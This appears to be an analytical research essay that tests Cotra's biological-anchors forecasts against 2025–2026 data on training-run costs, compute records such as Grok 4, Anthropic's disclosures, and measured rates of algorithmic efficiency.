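Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, thinks the disclosure, which says only "most", is also consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. He uses a figure of 3×10²⁶ FLOP for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0. That would cost about $600 million at the mid-2025 rent, or $300 million at the price per FLOP that xAI achieved with Grok 4. He guesses 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP for a still larger run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027, which would cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion at the same prices. These are one commenter's guesses, but they suggest that Anthropic's spending on its largest run was still below $1 billion in 2026 and close to exceeding it.

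OpenAI could already have spent $1 billion on a single training run. It committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A billion-dollar run would take 2% of that, and GPT-4.5 took nearly 6% of OpenAI's 2024 computing budget. Cotra's forecast also covers unreleased models, so the lack of a known billion-dollar run by July 2026 is only moderate evidence that none had taken place.

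### Where the rest of the computing budget goes

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024. Denain and Wu attribute about $5 billion of it to research and development, and only about $500 million of that to the final runs of models that OpenAI released, GPT-4.5 among them. The whole budget then divides roughly as follows:

| OpenAI's computing in 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
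| Final runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | $4.5 billion | 64% |
| Everything else, mainly serving users | $2 billion | 29% |

Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research computing bills when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final runs from the FLOP each model took, and compared it with those bills. Final runs made up 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Only MiniMax's share fits the idea that a company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked for others, and that share falls to 12.2% without its Hailuo models.

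These are shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the actual FLOP is probably higher.

The best evidence for 2026 comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on computation in the first half of the year. Most of this went to research and development, and an estimated third or less to serving customers. Research and development therefore took at least $4.5 billion in six months. One model at Kaplan's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would account for about 4% of that, or about 10% under the costlier assumption about reinforcement learning. Anthropic released several models that year, so its final training runs together could have taken a larger share.

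Spending on experiments seems to have grown faster than spending on final runs. For GPT-3, GPT-4 and similar models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much computation in total as its final run. Their central estimates of GPT-4's hardware cost are $90 million for all development and $40 million for the final run, a ratio of a little over two. OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was ten, the top of the range of 2 to 10 that Cotra had guessed for a whole project. The comparison is rough because a year's research budget also pays for work on later models.

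The spending forecast was meant to capture what a developer could afford. In 2024 OpenAI had $5 billion of research computing and put less than a tenth of it into its largest run. It could have paid for a $1 billion run that year by giving up some experiments. By that standard, Cotra's level for 2025 was too low, even though her figure for what the largest run would actually cost was about right or somewhat too high.

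That argument has a limit. Developers presumably spend on experiments because they expect to learn more from them than from a larger run, and some of what they learn makes the final run cheaper. If they moved all the money into one run, they would train a bigger model with worse methods.

### Growth after 2025

Cotra's projected growth of 1.4x a year from 2025 is much harder to judge than her projected level of spending. If the record had grown at that rate from Grok 4's $490 million, it would have reached about $690 million by July 2026 and $800 million by December. The known record had hardly moved by July, but so little change in one year isn't much evidence, because records come in jumps. If Nesov is right about the run planned for January 2027 and Anthropic pays as little per FLOP as xAI did, the record will have tripled in about two years, or grown roughly 1.75x a year.

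Total computing budgets have grown far faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on computation in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending has grown 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. If final training runs had kept a constant share of these budgets, spending on them would have grown as quickly. At Anthropic it evidently didn't, since most of the company's 2026 models used less computation than Grok 4 did a year earlier.

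Growth of 3x or 4x a year can't continue for long. Anthropic's spending in the third quarter was nearly $40 billion at an annual rate, and at 4x a year it would pass 1% of American GDP in about 18 months. Part of the recent growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated in the spring of 2026 that the leading AI developers together probably still used less than half of all AI computing power. They can therefore keep growing faster than the supply for a few more years. After that, their growth depends on how fast manufacturers can make chips and builders can finish data centres.

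Developers could also run short of money. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Some developers are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than they earn. Even so, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to stop growth in the near term.

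Cotra was therefore probably right that growth would slow after a rapid early rise, but it is unclear when. If growth returned to its 2016–2023 rate of 2.4x a year, the largest run in 2030 would cost about 14 times as much as it would after five years at her rate of 1.4x from the same starting point. If developers continue to favor spending on experiments, the cost of the largest run could stay close to her projection, or below it, even as total budgets multiply. Her rate looks too low for the next few years based on total budgets, but spending on the runs themselves doesn't yet suggest this.

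### How close anyone is to 1% of GDP

The AI industry's total spending has passed 1% of American GDP. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, or 2.3% of GDP, and Epoch AI described AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. Cotra's ceiling applies to a single project's final run, so neither figure breaks it. The industry's spending covers data centres that will serve many companies for years, and Axios notes that some of it goes on leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

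The table compares the various sums with a GDP of $30.5 trillion, the figure implied by Berg and Ho's numbers.

| Sum | Amount | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's final run, amortized | $0.49 billion | 0.002% |
| The largest known AI data centre | $35 billion | 0.11% |
| Anthropic's computing, third quarter of 2026 at a yearly rate | nearly $40 billion | 0.13% |
| OpenAI's planned computing in 2026 | about $50 billion | 0.16% |
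| Cotra's ceiling for one run | $305 billion | 1% |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies in 2026 | nearly $700 billion | 2.3% |

A training run would have to cost about 600 times as much as Grok 4's to reach the ceiling. Spending would reach that level around 2045 if it grows at the projected 1.4x a year, or around 2033 if it grows at 2.4x a year.

The hardware for a larger training run already exists. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Gemini Ultra, one of the two most expensive models of 2023, needed 35 megawatts. At mid-2025 H100 rental prices, 25 days of computation on the whole of New Carlisle would cost $1 billion.

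At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, a 100-day run uses up only about 9% of its hardware's value. For the amortized cost of such a run to reach $305 billion, or 1% of GDP, a project would need about $3.5 trillion of equipment, equal to several years of the entire industry's investment. If the run were costed at rental prices, which are about twice as high, the project would still need around $1.7 trillion of equipment.

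The historical precedents don't support a ceiling that high. Berg and Ho imagine an American national project that invests $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as NASA at its Apollo peak, and then devotes the hardware to one 100-day run. The amortized cost of that run would be about $65 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. Cotra based her ceiling on what governments once spent in a year on entire projects but applied it to the final run alone, so it is about five times what the Apollo precedent would justify on this accounting. A longer run, or pricing the hardware at rental rates, would narrow the gap. The difference wouldn't affect her projection until the late 2030s, when her projected spending reaches 0.2% of GDP.

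## Training computation of the largest models

Cotra's estimates for 2025, a $1 billion training run and 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, imply a run of 4×10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known run of that year produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July. Epoch AI estimates that this run used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which is 25% (0.1 orders of magnitude) more than Cotra's estimates imply.

Cotra seldom gets credit for her projection of training computation. Astral Codex Ten grades her growth rates for spending and hardware separately and doesn't multiply her 2025 levels for the two to get a number of operations. That number is arguably a fairer test than either factor, because it doesn't depend on whether an analyst prices chips by purchase or by rental.

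Cotra's forecast was also bold for 2020. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train, so reaching 4×10²⁶ FLOP in five years required growth of 4.2x a year. Epoch AI has measured growth of roughly 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Cotra's projection started too high, however. It assumed a $20 million run at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at the end of 2020, or 2×10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than six times the figure for GPT-3, although she meant to include unreleased models.

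### The record and how outsiders estimate it

The main steps from GPT-3 to Grok 4 were:

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3×10²³ | Published size and training data |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | Reported chips and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0×10²⁵ | Benchmark scores and some hardware details |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6×10²⁶ | Chips, training time and xAI's statements |
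| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | xAI's statements |

In the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok 3 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It used about nine times as much computation as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which held the record 14 months earlier. Grok 4 used less than 10% more than Grok 3.

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can calculate the computation directly:

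training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and about four more operations to work out how the parameter should change. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.15×10²³ FLOP. Meta also published the parameter and token counts for Llama 3.1-405B, and Epoch AI rates its estimate of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP for that model as high-precision.

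Most leading developers no longer publish either number. Outsiders then turn to the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilization

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that would yield 8.9×10²⁶ FLOP, so the estimated total of 5×10²⁶ implies 56% utilization. That is high, since Cotra assumed about a third and Grok 4's training included a lot of reinforcement learning, which usually lowers utilization. xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed, or one of the two estimates may be off. Both rest largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". At one-third utilization, 246 million hours would yield only 3×10²⁶ FLOP. A fair range for Grok 4 is therefore about 3 to 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and Cotra's number is in the middle of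 it.

If the hardware is secret too, Epoch AI estimates training computation from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose computation it knows. In tests on held-out models, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its true computation, and the estimate for Llama 3.1-405B was about two thirds of its true computation.

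This method also tends to give estimates that are too high for newer models, because the curve is fitted to older models and better algorithms let newer ones score higher with the same computation. Epoch AI declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason. It also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the extra computation they use when answering raises their scores.

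Estimates of GPT-4.5's training computation differ widely. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed the model at 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, with low confidence. Epoch AI also estimated that the training run cost about $400 million, which would have bought 2×10²⁶ FLOP at the rate OpenAI paid for GPT-4, or 4×10²⁶ at xAI's rate for Grok 4. At least one of the figures for GPT-4.5 is probably wrong by a factor of three or more, and OpenAI may have passed 10²⁶ FLOP at almost the same time as xAI.

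### Two errors in one product

Cotra's forecast of 4×10²⁶ FLOP is the product of $1 billion in spending and 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. It could have been nearly right because both factors were nearly right, or because one was too high and the other too low. Comparing the factors with Grok 4's training run can help distinguish these cases, but the result depends on what the run cost. The table uses 2025 dollars, which changes Cotra's figures to $1.2 billion and 3.3×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

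| | Cost of the run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast for 2025 | $1.2 billion | 3.3×10¹⁷ | 4×10²⁶ |
| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate of its cost | $490 million | 1.0×10¹⁸ | 5×10²⁶ |
| Grok 4, renting 246 million H100-hours at the mid-2025 price | $580 million | 8.6×10¹⁷ | 5×10²⁶ |
| Grok 4, renting at that price with one-third utilization | $980 million | 5.1×10¹⁷ | 5×10²⁶ |

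Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent 2.4 times less than Cotra forecast and got 3.1 times as much computation per dollar. These errors are −0.39 and +0.49 orders of magnitude, so lower spending almost completely offset better hardware, leaving total computation 0.10 orders of magnitude above the forecast.

The errors are smaller in the last row, which uses Cotra's own utilization assumption, but that row requires 420 million H100-hours. Epoch AI counts 246 million, which would cost $490 million to rent at about $2 an hour, the same as its depreciation-based estimate. If that count is right, Cotra's spending figure was about double the actual cost even at rental prices, and xAI made up the difference by getting more computation out of each chip. FLOP per dollar here is the FLOP divided by the cost, so the three rows for Grok 4 must agree on the total. They can show how the error divides between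 spending and FLOP per dollar, but they don't independently confirm the total.

The errors in FLOP per dollar and spending may not have cancelled purely by luck, since a developer that has settled on a certain size of model will spend less if computation turns out cheaper than expected. Correcting only one of them can make the projection of training computation less accurate, and Cotra's 2022 revision had this effect. She raised FLOP per dollar in 2025 to 3.8×10¹⁸ but became only a little less confident in the $1 billion run. Together, those figures give 3.8×10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times the computation used to train Grok 4.

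The split between spending and FLOP per dollar has little effect on the model's date at first, because only their product determines which training requirements a developer can meet. The split matters later, when the two approach their separate ceilings.

### What drove growth of 4x to 5x a year

Epoch AI has published several estimates of growth in training computation, from 4.2x a year since 2018 to 5x a year since 2020. Cotra's inputs imply growth of 4.2x a year from 2020 to 2025, which is within that range, and 1.87x a year after that. The disagreement is over whether growth would slow in 2025, as she assumed.

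The sources of the past growth give some idea of how long it could last. Epoch AI broke down the growth since 2018 for models that were among the largest of their time:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53x | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.65x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly, because Epoch AI lacks data on at least one of the three factors for many models. Among models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3x a year. Utilization may have added another 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI has utilization figures for only 22 models and left it out.

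These are not quite Cotra's categories. Newer chips are faster partly because they cost more, so the gain in speed per dollar is smaller than the gain in speed. Taking Epoch AI's estimate of 1.35x a year for price-performance, the growth divides as follows:

3.65x = 1.35x (cheaper computation) × 1.77x (more expensive clusters) × 1.53x (longer runs)

The first factor is close to Cotra's 1.32x. The other two multiply to 2.7x, which should match growth in the amortized cost of a run and lies within the interval around Cottier and colleagues' estimate of 2.4x. How the 2.7x divides between clusters and run length is less certain. In its study of compute thresholds, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest cluster grows about 3x a year, in which case longer runs would explain little of the 4.6x total.

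Astral Codex Ten counts run length as a factor that Cotra ignored. Her model has no separate term for it, but it doesn't need one if spending means the cost of the chip-hours a run uses, because renting the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much. Astral Codex Ten's calculation does need the extra term, because it defines spending as the money spent on chips and data centres, which is the same however long the run lasts. Combining growth in amortized cost with growth in run length counts the longer runs twice.

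Her model does omit a limit on the length of training runs. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months are wasteful. A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date can get more training time by starting earlier, but must then use older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of g each year, a run of L years is worth L × g⁻ᴸ, which is highest when L = 1/ln g. With Epoch AI's figures of 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for hardware, g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

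On the past trend, training runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2x a year to 2.7x, or from 5x to 3.6x. Developers could keep up the old pace only by adding chips faster. In one Epoch AI scenario, growth of 4.6x a year continues to 2030. The largest cluster by then costs $200 billion, nearly six times as much as the largest known site in 2026. After 2030, investment growth in the scenario falls to 20% a year as power and chips run short.

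Cotra was therefore right to expect a slowdown at some point, but placing it too early would greatly underestimate later training runs. If the largest run grew 1.87x a year from 4×10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach 9×10²⁷ FLOP in 2030. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from Grok 4 would instead bring it to between 5×10²⁹ and 1.6×10³⁰ FLOP, about 60 to 170 times as much.

### The record since Grok 4

The first evidence from the period Cotra's rate covers is closer to the slow growth she projected than to the old trend of 4x to 5x a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the old trend had continued from July 2025, the record would have reached 3.5 to 4.8×10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. At Cotra's rate, it would have reached 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP.

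The largest training run may have used more computation than the largest known one. Epoch AI's data cover only models that developers have announced, and its study of thresholds assumed that the largest models usually become public. That assumption was weaker by late 2026. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased internal models from August to November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosures.

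In one of those disclosures, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took at most 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many took far less. GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore took less than five times as much computation as GPT-4, which implies growth of no more than about 1.7x a year.

The pattern had appeared before 2026 and at other companies. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. The models that set records for computation, such as Grok 4, were often no better than smaller ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that Grok 4 may have lacked algorithmic improvements that other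 laboratories had found through experiments.

From GPT-4's release to Grok 4's, the computation of the largest training run grew about 3.9x a year, while that of most leading models grew much more slowly. Cotra forecast the largest run, so her figure of 4×10²⁶ still holds, but using the largest run to infer how much computation the best models need will produce an overestimate.

Kaplan's remark that public estimates typically run too high has limited effect on the record, because none of the record-setting runs was Anthropic's. It does cast doubt on estimates for models whose developers disclose little. None of the Claude figures in Epoch AI's list has a high-precision rating, and the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1×10²⁵ to 1.0×10²⁶. If estimates for the newest models in a five-year trend were all four times too high and those for the oldest were right, actual growth would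 be 3.8x a year instead of the measured 5x, which is still twice Cotra's rate.

Estimates of training computation can realistically be off by a factor of four. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov explains that he had estimated about 3×10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, assuming 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) and 120 tokens of training data per parameter. After the disclosure he guessed 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7×10²⁵. Because he assumed that data grow in proportion to parameters, his estimate scales with the square of the parameter count. Cutting that count by 30% halves the estimate, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again.

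Kaplan said "most", so some runs may have been larger, and several releases may share one base model. Nesov suspects that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with further training. If so, the number of releases is weak evidence about the size of the largest run. Anthropic also had a policy reason to publicise the figure. Laws in California and New York regulate models using a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and since June 2026 the company has called for a threshold of 10²⁵. This policy interest is a reason to read the wording closely, but it doesn't cast doubt on the figure.

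### Counting reinforcement learning

Comparisons across years also depend on what counts as training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much computation for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as for later training (post-training), so analysts could ignore the latter. Developers then found ways to use far more reinforcement learning productively in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let them cut pretraining computation about tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a $20 million pretraining run followed by $2 million of the new post-training matches a $200 million run followed by $2 million of the older kind.

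That explains why OpenAI could train GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. It was quicker to apply the new methods to a smaller model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, expanding it further takes about as much computation as expanding the whole run.

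Anthropic's count of under 10²⁶ FLOP includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes. For other models, reinforcement learning's share of training depends on whether it is measured in cost or FLOP. Suppose a developer spends equal chip-hours on pretraining and reinforcement learning, with 40% utilization in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then accounts for half of the cost but only a fifth of the FLOP. Someone who assumes that equal chip-hours mean equal FLOP would overestimate the total FLOP by 60%.

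The boundaries of a training run are also unclear. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the computation used to train the larger. Epoch AI's main study of the trend excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their computation to simulate games. As more of language models' training consists of generating attempts at tasks and learning from them, they become more like these two systems, and the exclusion becomes harder to justify.

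Developers do, however, have the hardware for larger runs. At one-third utilization, Anthropic's New Carlisle site, which has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days and 2×10²⁷ in 100 days. The 100-day total is four times Grok 4's and nearly three times the 7.5×10²⁶ that Cotra's inputs imply for 2026. Her model concerns what a developer could afford to train, and by that standard her 2026 projection was already too low, even though no known run had reached it.

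According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. If so, the largest run could stop being a useful measure of progress, even though computation as a whole would remain what he calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic, however, seems to be planning a larger run. If its postponed run takes the 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP that Nesov guesses and ends in mid-2027, the record will have grown 1.7x a year since Grok 4. Before the disclosure, Nesov had expected a leading model of 2027 to take 6×10²⁷, counted in 8-bit operations, which would have meant growth of 3.5x a year.

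## Algorithmic efficiency: the largest gap between projection and measurement

Cotra's projections for spending and hardware, multiplied together, came within about 25% of Grok 4's training computation. Her projection for algorithms missed by far more. She expected better algorithms to cut the computation needed for transformative AI by a factor of 1.22 to 1.41 a year. Later studies mostly found gains of 2.5x a year or more for existing kinds of AI, and 3x is the usual round figure. Over six years, her rates give a gain of 3x to 8x, while 3x a year gives about 730x, a difference of 2.0 to 2.3 orders of magnitude.

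Most of these measurements cover years before 2025, when Cotra's rates begin. They are still a fair test of those rates, because she chose the rates by adjusting the historical record, and these measurements improve that record. She also expected no sharp change in algorithmic progress in 2025. Earlier data would be an unfair test of her spending projection, which slows sharply that year.

### From AlexNet to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years

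Cotra's main source was an image-recognition experiment in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The baseline was AlexNet, a neural network that set a record for classifying photographs in 2012. Hernandez and Brown retrained leading designs from the following seven years, stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations used. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Across the series, the computation required halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

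The gain came partly from fewer passes through the training images and partly from less computation per pass. The starting point makes little difference to the rate. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes, the gain would have been 30-fold, and the computation required would still have halved every 17 months.

Cotra had two other sources, according to the passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. In the first, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimization problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, a speedup of 1.9x a year. The second, a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, covered six fields, mostly outside machine learning. Cotra did not examine the survey in detail and relied on a colleague's reading that halving times in those fields ranged from 13 to 36 months.

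She then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. She reasoned that large groups of researchers can work directly on image recognition and optimization because these are narrow problems with clear scores. Nobody can measure the compute needed to train a transformative model that doesn't exist, so that amount would fall only when a method developed for something else happened to carry over. She also thought such a model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She saw "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment and expected some readers to prefer adjusting in the other direction.

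Hernandez and Brown had reported faster progress in translation. A Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beat a three-year-old system with 61 times less computation, an efficiency gain of 3.9x a year. They also cautioned that the 44-fold figure could strongly understate progress because it left out new capabilities.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of AlexNet, arguing that matching an old image classifier is an easy task and that gains come faster on hard ones. If the true rate is 3x a year, relying on the AlexNet result accounts for about two thirds to three quarters of Cotra's shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from her decision to lengthen the halving time.

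### Later measurements

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, also studied image classifiers, but they used published results instead of retraining the networks. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's performance from its training computation and its year. The halving time then follows from the relative size of the two effects:

halving time in years = ln 2 × (effect of computation ÷ effect of one year)

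The first effect is the improvement from raising the logarithm of computation by one, and the second is the improvement from one more year of research at the same computation. If doubling the computation helps as much as nine months of research, then nine months of research halves the computation needed for the same performance.

The study estimated a halving time of 8.95 months, or progress of 2.5x a year. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, or 10x to 1.4x a year. The slow end is slightly slower than Cotra's fastest rate of one halving every 24 months, so this study alone could not rule that rate out.

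*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) applied a similar method to more than 200 test results from language models released between 2012 and 2023. The computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x, and the whole range is above Cotra's rates. The study is the main source of the commonly cited figure of 3x a year.

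How well a model predicts text is only one measure of what it can do, and most benchmarks soon become too easy to distinguish between new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability. It estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given point on the scale falls about sixfold a year, or by half every 4.6 months.

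*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also checks the trend directly in an appendix. It groups models of similar capability and picks out those that used less training computation than any earlier model in the group. It also tracks how capability rose among models with about the same training computation.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks models that set a new record for reaching a given benchmark score with the least training computation, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved 16x to 60x a year from 2023 to 2025.

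| Level of performance held fixed | Period | Halving time | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (Cotra's projection) | From 2025 | 24 to 42 months | 1.22x to 1.41x |
| AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7x |
| Accuracy on images | From 2012 | 9 months (3.6 to 25) | 2.5x (1.4x to 10x) |
| Prediction of text | 2012–2023 | 8 months (5 to 14) | 2.8x (1.8x to 5.3x) |
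| Capability on many benchmarks combined | To 2025 | 4.6 months | 6x |
| Benchmark score, including post-training | 2023–2025 | 2 to 3 months | 16x to 60x |

Cotra expected progress to be slower on a broad target than on a narrow one, but the broader measures in the table show faster progress. The studies differ in period and method, so this pattern doesn't prove that breadth speeds up progress, but it does count against her main reason for lengthening the halving time. Language models turned out to be a general enough proxy that researchers who improved them also improved AI performance in mathematics, programming and much else.

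### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the largest gain in algorithmic efficiency saves a different proportion of computation in different training runs, which makes the growth factors above harder to use. Gundlach and colleagues started from the result for language models, a 22,000-fold gain over about ten years, and tried to trace it to particular inventions.

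For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which are tiny by current standards, they found that the gain could be as low as 20-fold, or about 1.35x a year. That is less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over a decade. At the scale of the largest runs of 2023, they could account for much more:

3,360x ≈ 350x (Transformers) × 3.7x (more data per parameter) × 2.6x (everything else)

The 350x is the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. This advantage makes up 72% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude, and grows with the size of the training run. The 3.7x comes from the discovery, published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, that developers had been building models too large for their amount of training text.

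The largest gain in this breakdown came from the Transformer, which dates from 2017 and which GPT-3 already used. Cotra's requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020, so her starting point already includes that gain. That leaves the Chinchilla gain and whatever part of the 2.6x came after 2020. Together they make 3.7x to 9.6x between 2020 and 2023, or 1.5x to 2.1x a year. Even the low end is above Cotra's fastest rate, but the high end is well below 3x a year.

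Ho and colleagues considered gains that grow with scale in their 2024 study but left them out of their main model. When they let the benefit of extra parameters and data change over time, the fitted changes were very small and the model predicted no better. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence because they trained both designs and compared them, but they had to extrapolate from small experiments to the largest runs of 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines benchmark data, had too few suitable models to test for an effect of scale.

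If gains depend on scale, the measured rate also depends on how fast developers increase computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case. Let C be a model's capability, A the quality of its algorithms and T its training computation. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

and researchers calculate algorithmic progress as C ÷ T. Suppose instead that

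C = min(A, T) × T

so that better algorithms help only up to the level that the available computation can exploit. When algorithms are ahead of computation, C equals T². If computation grows 4.2x a year, C grows 17.6x, and a researcher using the first formula would report algorithmic progress of 4.2x a year. If growth in computation slowed to the 1.87x that Cotra's inputs imply, the same researcher would report only 1.87x. Someone who combined 4.2x for algorithms with 1.87x for computation would be far too optimistic.

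The real relationship presumably lies between the two formulas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that causation could run the other way, since researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to grow. If computation stopped growing, they could look instead for methods that work better at the existing size.

Over a single year the distortion is probably modest. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company uses 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3×10²⁵ in 2026, and would have needed 10²⁶ to match the 2026 model with its 2025 algorithms. The apparent gain is 3.3x, but the new algorithms might save only 2.5x at the 2025 scale.

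Davidson is concerned with a period when algorithms improve but computation stays constant, so he needs the smaller number. Cotra's model assumes that training runs grow every year, and most of her anchors require far more computation than anyone has used. Methods that help most at large scale could therefore reduce her requirement by more than results from existing models indicate, if the trend continues to that scale.

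### Better data

Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same images, so their method could not capture gains from better data. For language models, those gains may be larger than those from better network designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published training recipes and public text datasets from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

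Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better network design and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives roughly 44x, or 1.9x a year. By coincidence, Hernandez and Brown found the same total for images over seven years. Network design and training methods alone improved 1.24x a year, which is within Cotra's range. For small models, then, she was about right on these, and most of the gap comes from data.

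Patel and Han warn against applying the split to large models. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one can learn from much more material of lower quality. Many improvements in model design also don't save computation at small scale, but make it possible to use more computation by preventing failures in long training runs on many chips. Both effects would reduce the share of progress due to data in the largest runs.

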